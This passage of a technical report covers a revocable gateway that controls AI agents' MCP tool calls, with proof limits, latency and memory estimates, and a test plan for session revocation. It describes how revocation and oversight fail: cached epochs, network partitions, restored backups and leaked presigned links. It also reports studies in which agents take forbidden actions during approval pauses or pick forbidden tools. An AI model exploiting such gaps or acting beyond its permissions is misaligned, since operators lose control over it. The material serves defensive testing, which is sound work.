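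The proofs divide memory locations into private ones, which only trusted code may use, and public ones, which any code may use. A value is safe to share if no program can extract a private location from it. The main theorem, called robust safety, is that if trusted code has been verified in Swasey and colleagues' logic to share only safe values, no untrusted program can make that code's internal checks fail.

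Their caretaker consists of a lock and an `enabled` switch. Each wrapped function takes the lock, checks the switch and then runs. Disabling the caretaker takes the same lock, so it waits for any call under way. Once the disabling finishes, untrusted code can't reach the protected data until someone enables the caretaker again. In their example, untrusted code must only find even numbers in one location. The trusted code disables the caretaker, stores a 1 there, replaces it with a 0 and enables the caretaker again. The proof shows that untrusted code can never read the 1.

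Swasey and colleagues' membrane transforms every value that crosses it, including function arguments and results, much as Miller's does. One version uses a two-way table to swap private locations for public stand-ins, and stops if it meets a location that isn't in the table. This table is similar to the gateway's alias table. But the membrane cannot be revoked, so they prove revocation for the caretaker and wrapping for the membrane, but not both for a single revocable membrane.

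The proofs don't carry over to a gateway because they rely on features of the programming language:

| In the proofs | At an MCP gateway |
|---|---|
| Plain data crosses unchanged, and no program can turn it into a reference | `bsk_7` is plain data, and the shop accepts it as a reference |
| Untrusted code starts without references and can't invent one | Anyone can copy a handle from an email or guess a short one |
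| The language can tell a reference from a number | The gateway relies on a catalog that people maintain |
| One lock puts calls and disabling in order | The shop may finish a call after the cut, and copies of the gateway may briefly disagree about the epoch |

Because the proofs treat plain data as safe to share, a membrane that passed `bsk_7` straight to the agent could still satisfy the specification.

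The proofs also cover only the case where disabling finishes. If a wrapped function never returns, it keeps the lock and disabling waits forever. A gateway that held such a lock during each call would have the same problem if a server never replied. The `revoke_and_wait` function avoids this problem.

A narrower proof seems feasible, showing that the gateway puts a real handle in a catalogued handle argument only by translating a live alias that the caller is allowed to use. This property concerns only the gateway's own code and table. The proof would have to assume that the catalog lists every argument that accepts a handle, because a server might accept a basket number in a field that its description calls a comment.

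## Estimating the overhead

A membrane at the gateway delays every tool call, uses memory for the alias table and requires someone to describe each tool's handles. There is no complete system to measure, so an estimate has to combine measurements of separate parts.

### Checks and rewriting

Checks are very fast when everything they need is already in memory. Suresh and Gao timed AgentCap over 10,000 iterations and report medians of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 for a three-level delegation chain. The chain is the closest match to the gateway's ancestor checks. The figures exclude network time, and Suresh and Gao don't name the hardware or say how long the slowest checks took.

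*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) timed HCP, a research system that also gives agents opaque handles. HCP added 0.26 milliseconds to a file copy (one read and one write) in one set of runs and 0.31 milliseconds in another. A plain access control list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds. These tests all ran on one machine, without a real network. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a proxy that checks each call's arguments against a stored schema. The check added 0.47 milliseconds, also without a real network.

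Rewriting a request should also take little time. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba Cloud's production gateway, which translates MCP calls into requests to older web services. The median translation time was less than 35 microseconds for a typical call with fewer than 20 fields, and 143 microseconds for a call with 100 fields. Searching a long page of results for known handles would take longer.

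Storage is usually the slow part. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, timed a proxy that filters tool lists by the agent's role. The proxy's median delay was 1.523 milliseconds, including 1.385 for the database query and 0.047 for checking the agent's token. *CATP* (2026) reports about 85 milliseconds per call, but this includes loading the policy and saving an audit record safely to disk. The alias scheme needs a similar write before it gives out an alias for a background job, but not for every call.

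General-purpose policy software can also be slow. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a control layer added a median of 12.4 milliseconds in simulated runs, of which the policy engine took 6.8. The gateway doesn't need such an engine to compare an epoch and look up a row.

### The extra hop

The latency added by the hop depends mostly on where the gateway runs. In *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) measured a median of 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP call over HTTP within one computer. They modeled rather than measured the figure for a server on another machine in the same region, which is about 30 milliseconds.

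Several tests time the gateway itself. Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway MCP Performance* compares two open-source gateways using a tool that repeats its input. Tetrate sells related products, but it published the code and the raw output, which shows microseconds where the text says milliseconds. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) measures Envoy, a widely used general-purpose proxy, in a test application. *Cartograph* (2026) times a small MCP gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) tests a company's gateway for requests to AI models at up to 2,262 requests a second.

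| Source | Time added per request | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrate, agentgateway | 0.08 ms | Network distance and access rules |
| Tetrate, Envoy AI Gateway | 0.30 ms | Network distance and access rules |
| *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* | 3.4 ms | Anything specific to MCP |
| *Cartograph* | 5 ms | Heavy load; the test had only ten trials |
| *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* | 4 ms median; 99% of requests within about 11 ms | Rewriting responses, and checking callers afresh |

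Ten milliseconds per call is a cautious estimate of the overhead of a nearby gateway. Percentages are a poor guide because they depend on how long the rest of the call takes. Cartograph adds 5 milliseconds, which is only 0.8% of a call because each call also spends about 650 milliseconds starting a program and connecting to it. Envoy adds 3.4 milliseconds, which is 47% of an average request in a much faster application.

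The gateway can save some of this time by keeping its connections to tool servers open. When Li and colleagues made that change, mean latency fell by 51.7%.

### A budget for 300 calls

Suppose the agents in the basket example make 300 tool calls, one after another. In Liu's tests, the model itself, GPT-6.1 Sol, took a median of 4.6 seconds per request. The table assumes one model request for each tool call.

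| Step | Per call | 300 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.15 ms | 45 ms |
| Rewriting the request and the result | 0.3 ms | 90 ms |
| Extra hop | 10 ms | 3 s |
| The model's own time | 4.6 s | 23 minutes |

The gateway adds about 3.1 seconds, or 0.2% of the model's time. If 30 of the calls start background jobs and each needs an 85-millisecond write, the gateway adds another 2.6 seconds. Users would probably notice these delays less than the tasks that a strict policy blocks.

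The gateway takes up a larger share of the total time when the agent writes a program that makes the calls. If the program makes all 300 calls without consulting the model, and the shop answers each in 50 milliseconds, the work takes 15 seconds without the gateway and about 18 with it. Running the gateway on the same machine as the program would remove most of the added time.

### Live and cached epoch checks

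This budget assumes one copy of the gateway holds the session record in memory. A busy service runs several copies, and any of them may receive the next call. For revocation to take effect on that call, each copy must read the epoch from a shared store on every call. The read must return the current value, because a lagging replica delays revocation just as a cache does.

With a local database as fast as Uppala's, live reads would add about 0.4 seconds to 300 calls. Li and colleagues' production figures suggest a higher overhead. Their gateway looks up each session to find the server that holds its state. With one copy of the gateway, the mean response time was 4.59 milliseconds, including 3.45 for session handling. With four copies, calls often reached a copy that didn't have the session's data, and the mean rose to 16.26 milliseconds. Without sessions, the mean stayed near 2.8 milliseconds.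 With four copies, session handling therefore added about 13.5 milliseconds per call, which would add about 4 seconds to 300 calls, or only 0.3% of the model's time. A live epoch check may well take less time, because these lookups involve more than reading one counter.

Alternatively, each copy can cache the epoch for *t* seconds. A revoked session can then keep acting for up to *t* seconds after the copy sent its last read. The table assumes that all calls reach the same copy.

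| Cache time | Epoch reads for 300 calls, one every 4.6 s | Most calls after revocation, one every 4.6 s | Most calls after revocation, one every 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 s | 150 | 1 | About 100 |
| 30 s | 43 | 6 | About 600 |

Caching the epoch saves little for a single agent that waits for its model between calls. It saves far more for a fast program, but a delay in revocation also does the most damage there. As with token introspection, the gateway could cache the epoch for reads but check it live before any call that spends money or deletes something.

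The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* shows a risk of caching. Each copy of the gateway regularly polls for new policies and keeps the last good version if an update fails to load. This is sensible for spending limits, but a copy that treated epochs the same way could admit an ended session for as long as the fault lasted. A cached epoch must therefore expire after *t* seconds even if the store is unreachable. The gateway also shows administrators which policy version they have saved and which is in force. Operators who end a session likewise need to see whether the change has only been saved or is already in force.

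Some gateways avoid a shared store. In *The Reality and Performance of MCP Traffic Routing with Envoy AI Gateway*, Barrera and Hughberg explain that their gateway encrypts its routing information into a session identifier that the client keeps. Any copy of the gateway can decrypt the identifier, so there is no shared store whose failure would stop all traffic. They designed this for MCP's old sessions, and it has the same weakness as a signed token, because the identifier stays valid after an operator ends the session.

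Their measurements also suggest that key derivation could slow a gateway that encrypts handles inside aliases. Under the default settings, deriving the encryption key takes 100,000 rounds of computation and adds tens of milliseconds per session. With about 100 rounds, it adds 1 to 2 milliseconds. A gateway could avoid repeating the derivation by preparing a strong key once, at startup.

Li and colleagues are moving towards a compromise in which the session identifier names the gateway copy that owns the session. A membrane could put the same hint in each agent's key. The owner would read the epoch from memory, and other copies would ask the owner for it. The epoch would still need durable storage in case the owner crashed.

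### Keeping tool lists cacheable

Before MCP dropped sessions, clients had to fetch every server's tool list again for each sub-agent. Alexander notes that with many short-lived sub-agents, this could create more traffic than the tool calls. Now a client can fetch each list once and share it among sub-agents, so it makes one fetch per server instead of one per server for each sub-agent.

A gateway that tailors its lists can undo this saving. Suppose one client runs five sessions while its cached lists are fresh, each with 20 sub-agents that use the same ten servers:

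| Tool lists | Number of fetches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Servers | 10 |
| Different for each session | Sessions × servers | 50 |
| Different for each sub-agent | Sessions × sub-agents × servers | 1,000 |

If each session has its own token, clients can share a tool list only when the gateway marks it public, even if their lists are identical. Marking it public is safe if the list contains no aliases or confidential tools.

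At 10 milliseconds each, 1,000 fetches take only 10 seconds. Tailored tool lists may add more overhead at the model, because they can reduce how much processing a model service reuses. The service can often reuse its processing of an opening passage that is identical across requests, and tool lists can make up most of that passage. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP gateways and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With gateways that show agents the full list, GPT-5.4's average use rose from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn.

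The simplest solution is to give every agent the same tool list and enforce permissions when an agent makes a call, but agents will then try tools they aren't allowed to use. In Uppala's adversarial tasks, three models chose a forbidden tool 48.5% to 68.5% of the time when they could see it and had no instructions about permissions. The gateway would refuse these calls, but each refusal wastes a model request.

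A fixed list containing a search tool avoids both problems, because the gateway can filter the search results for each agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, gateways that let agents look up tools used only 12,600 tokens per turn with 1,500 extra tools. GPT-5.4 completed 85.6% of ordinary tasks with lookup and 83.3% with full lists, but the older GPT-5.1 completed only 42.0% with lookup, compared with 65.3% with full lists. Each search took about 0.2 seconds in Li and colleagues' system.

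### Memory for 100,000 aliases

A row in the alias table is small. The alias, real handle, parent, and identifiers for the server, session and agent take perhaps 150 bytes, and the epoch, expiry time and permissions another 50. The gateway also needs two indexes, one to find a row by its alias and one to find an existing alias for a real handle. Allowing 300 bytes for these and the programming language's own overhead gives:

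```
100,000 rows × 500 bytes = 50 megabytes
```

Liu's measurements suggest this estimate is about right. After 1,000 file copies, HCP held 2,000 tasks and 10,003 audit entries, and its memory use had grown by 7.7 megabytes, or roughly 640 bytes per record. At that size, 100,000 aliases would take 64 megabytes.

Saved request state could take much more space, because the gateway has to keep the server's original string. If each string were 4 kilobytes, 100,000 of them would need 400 megabytes.

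The gateway can delete an ended session's rows from the table once cleanup is complete, because it refuses any alias without a row. Audit records must last longer, so they belong on disk or in a separate store. Otherwise, at HCP's rate, a million file copies would fill 7.7 gigabytes of memory.

### The labor of describing tools

People's time is likely to be the largest overhead. For AgentCap's benchmarks, Suresh and Gao had to assign each tool an action, a resource and a set of permitted purposes, and mark its sensitive arguments. A membrane's catalog needs less detail about purposes but must classify every argument as a handle or data.

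Zheng and colleagues collected 11,118 tools from 251 real MCP servers, an average of 44 per server. At a guess of three minutes per tool, describing the tools on ten average servers would take 22 hours, and describing the whole collection would take about 14 working weeks.

Software could draft the catalog. Li and colleagues use a language model to read tool descriptions and extract rules that link patterns of identifiers to kinds of object, such as a cloud server. With these rules, their tool search included the right tool in its first 15 results 99.7% of the time, up from 80.8%. A person should still review the draft, because a mistake in the catalog can let a handle bypass the membrane, while errors in tool search only make it less useful. In Liu's tests on real MCP servers, every control let a secret out when its label was missing or wrong.

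The work continues as tools change. The SchemaCaps proxy automatically accepts or suspends each changed tool. It held up calls while it decided, which took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 10.5 seconds. With a similar check that suspends any tool with a new argument, a person would need to review only the suspended tools.

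## Testing that revocation works

Mistakes in the catalog can go unnoticed in normal use, so before accepting a gateway, an operator has to end sessions on purpose and then try every handle. No published test covers the full design, but studies of related systems show which failures to look for.

### How agent frameworks fail to stop work

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, have their own controls for cancelling a run, limiting its time or pausing it for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Short scripts, without an AI model, started an action and then stopped or paused the run, and a log recorded whether the action still happened. Zhu and Wang cite the results as evidence for an external gate.

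| Failure | Frameworks affected | Test for the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned work: an action happens after the caller learns that the run was cancelled | 6 of 6 | End the session during a slow purchase, then check the shop's orders |
| An action happens after the caller learns of a timeout | 3 of 6 | Let the session's lease expire during a slow purchase, then check the orders |
| Replayed execution: a resumed run repeats an action it had already completed | 2 of 5 | Pause after a purchase and resume; the shop should have one order |
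| Leakage between siblings: one branch waits for approval while another acts | 5 of 5 | Suspend the session while both sub-agents have purchases ready; the shop should have no order before the decision |

The last row excludes CrewAI because CrewAI asks for a person's review only after a tool has run. In three Python frameworks, cancellation stopped asynchronous tools but not tools running on a separate thread, so the operator should test every kind of tool in use.

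An epoch check can't prevent replayed execution, because a resumed session is live and its calls are valid. The gateway or the shop also has to detect a repeated purchase, for instance by checking a unique key.

Khan then gave four models three tasks that tended to provoke the sibling leak. The forbidden action happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but never when an external gate checked each action. The leak seems rarer in everyday work. In 71 batches of calls from ordinary customer-service tasks, two models never combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes combined two consequential actions. A live model may therefore never produce the dangerous combination during a test, so the test should use scripts to make the calls.

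### The procedure

The operator needs a test shop with fake payments and its own record of every order.

1. Start a session with a lead agent and two sub-agents, and create at least one handle of every kind in the session's inventory.
2. Record each handle's alias, real value and holder. Search the servers' records and the agents' transcripts as well as the gateway's table, because the table omits any handle that the catalog missed.
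3. Have each holder use its handles once, to show that they work.
4. Start several slow calls, then end the session at a random moment.
5. Replay every handle from the lead agent, from each sub-agent and from an unrelated session under the same login. Send the calls to every copy of the gateway, and repeat them until the longest cache time has passed.
6. Read the servers' records to see which effects happened, and when.

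After a session ends, the gateway rejects its agents' keys before it checks any alias, so the replay in step 5 doesn't test the alias table. A second pass should raise the epoch but leave the session live, so the keys still work and only the old aliases fail. A third pass should cut off only the second sub-agent and check that the first can continue.

### Repeating the test under faults

| Change to the test | Fault it can reveal |
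|---|---|
| Present `bsk_7` instead of its alias, first through the gateway and then directly to the shop | An argument that the gateway doesn't check, or a route around the gateway |
| Kill and restart the gateway just after it confirms the revocation | A new epoch that existed only in memory |
| Restore a backup made before the cut | An old session record that makes the aliases valid again |
| Disconnect one copy of the gateway from the session records before the cut | A cached epoch that never expires |

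Khan's gate passed a similar restart test. It writes each cancellation to disk before confirming it, so it still refused late calls after Khan killed and restarted the process. When the gate was unreachable, the tools didn't run.

It's easy to forget to test a restored backup. A backup taken before the revocation lists `ses_41` as live at epoch 1, so restoring it makes every alias from that session work again. The gateway should end all sessions in a restored backup before it accepts any calls, or keep revocations in a separate log that the restore can't overwrite.

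Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested revocation during a network partition in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still saved and acknowledged the revocation, so delivery appeared successful. Its four gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 calls and accepted all of them, and every accepted call changed a file or a database. After the connection returned, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

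A status message is not enough to show that revocation worked. Liu and colleagues compared rules for judging revocation on eight cases. In seven of them, revocation was incomplete or unproven. A rule that relied on the receiver's saved copy wrongly passed all seven. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway wrongly passed five, including cases where a call had already gone through. Their own rule also requires evidence that no effect occurred, and under it a late confirmation doesn't erase a violation.

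The test should also run at the load the operator expects. *Airlock*, by Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), describes a system that traces which agents have read a faulty output and blocks the actions that could follow from it. In 54 runs with seven agents, the system prevented every harmful action after the alarm. With 63 agents, its central log fell far behind, and only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful actions after the alarm.

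### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last accepted call | Time from the trigger, such as the user's click, to the last call that any gateway or server accepts | Starting the clock when the gateway processes the order |
| Live handles | Share of recorded handles that still work for anyone | Counting only handles in the gateway's table |
| Late effects | Number of changes that servers commit after the trigger | Relying on the gateway's log instead of the servers' records |
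| Wrong refusals | Share of legitimate calls that the gateway refuses | Testing without any legitimate work |

The time from revocation to the last accepted call depends on when the revocation happens. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that checks agents' changes to cloud systems and polls for revocations every five seconds. After a revocation, the prototype took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing all requests. A script that always revoked just before a poll would have measured almost no delay, so step 4 revokes at a random moment.

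The same revocation delay can allow more damage when the agent works faster. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) bounds the number of unauthorized operations by the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. The test report should therefore give the number of effects that occurred after the revocation trigger, as well as the delay in seconds. It should also separate calls permitted before the trigger from those permitted after it.

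A gateway that refused everything would do well on the first three measures. Zhan and colleagues tested Google's A2A software, which connects agents to one another. Cancelling all the agents prevented harmful actions in all 42 runs but saved none of the healthy work at risk. Cancelling only the faulty agent saved a median of 94% of that work but prevented harm in 12 runs. To measure wrong refusals, the operator should keep an unrelated session working throughout the test.

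### The control run

A handle may fail after revocation only because it expired, the shop was down or the test script used the wrong key. The control run repeats the procedure in a fresh session with revocation switched off, much like Santos-Grueiro's version of Portico that never closed its grants. If the handle works in the control run but fails in the real one, revocation probably caused the failure.

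Many calls are refused in both runs. With holder-bound grants, only 6 of the 16 combinations of alias and caller in the basket example should work before the cut. For example, the first sub-agent can't use the second's browser, and the unrelated session can't use any of the four aliases. A test that counted all 16 refusals after the cut would wrongly attribute ten of them to revocation.

Live agents make the comparison harder because they react to refusals. When Liu and colleagues let an agent choose its own calls, it made 31 calls after a working revocation, and the gateway refused all of them. When the revocation failed to reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls and caused 145 effects. In three of the 20 runs with working revocation, the agent made no further calls. Those runs provide no evidence about revocation, so Liu and colleagues reported them separately.

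The operator should also check that the test fails when the gateway is broken, for instance by removing the epoch check and rerunning the test. Khan deliberately put five faults into the gate's code, and the test suites caught all five, including one that appeared only when two requests arrived at the same time.

### A sample result

Suppose the basket session has ten handles and a test produces this invented result:

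| Handles | Number | Control run | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket, checkout job and an earlier order | 3 | Work | The gateway refuses them |
| Browsers | 2 | Work | The gateway refuses them |
| Saved request state | 1 | Works | The gateway refuses the retry |
| Weekly repeat order and webhook subscription | 2 | Work | The shop has cancelled both |
| Access token for the shop | 1 | Works | The shop refuses it |
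| Pre-signed download link for an invoice | 1 | Works | Still works |

```
time to last accepted call:  0.3 s through the gateway;
                             over 30 min for the link (test ended)
live handles:                1 of 10
late effects:                0 orders, 4 invoice downloads
wrong refusals:              0 of 200
```

The operator should reject this version even though nine handles stopped working, because one still works and anyone who has the link can download the user's invoice. The damage is limited, since the link opens one file and can't place an order.

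The link survived because the catalog listed its field as plain data, so the gateway passed it to the agent unchanged. The storage service checks only the link's signature, its expiry time and the credential that signed it, and has no record of `ses_41`. If the shop uses Amazon S3, the link could last up to seven days, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*.

To disable the link immediately, the shop can delete the file or revoke the credential that signed the link. Revoking the credential also breaks every other link it signed, possibly including links to other customers' invoices. WithSecure's *Pre-signed at your service* warns that an intruder can keep using such a link after the server that created it is shut down, unless someone also revokes the server's current sessions with the storage service.

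For later sessions, the operator should list the field as a handle. The agent then gets an alias, and the gateway downloads the file itself after checking the session. If files are too large for that, the shop can create each link only when someone requests the file. AWS's *Appendix A* describes this approach in the S3 website, where each download link lasts five minutes. A leaked link would still work for up to five minutes, so the operator must either accept in writing that delay or require single-use links. An AWS storage blog post explains how to build them.

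The new test should include a download that starts just before revocation. S3 checks a link's expiry time only when a request arrives, so a large download can continue after the link expires.

### How many clean trials are enough

One clean trial can easily miss a fault that appears only occasionally. If revocation fails in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of *n* independent trials all passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

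| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Khan's gate allowed all 20 legitimate changes in a customer-service test, but by the same rule, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as 15%.

The trials must be independent. Ten handles from one session count as one trial, because they all depend on the same epoch. Repeating an identical script also adds little. Liu and colleagues got exactly the same counts in all 30 rounds of their partition test, and again on a second set of machines, so they didn't treat the rounds as a random sample. Each trial should use a new session and vary the moment of revocation, the order of the calls and the copy of the gateway that receives them.

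Varied trials can also show where a fault is. When Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request leaked, but none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did.

Bounding the revocation failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes 300 sessions without a failure under each condition. The five conditions (aliases, real handles, a restart, a restored backup and a partition) need 1,500 sessions, or 25 hours at one minute each. If revocation fails in one of 300 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the operator should restart the count, because the earlier sessions tested a different system.
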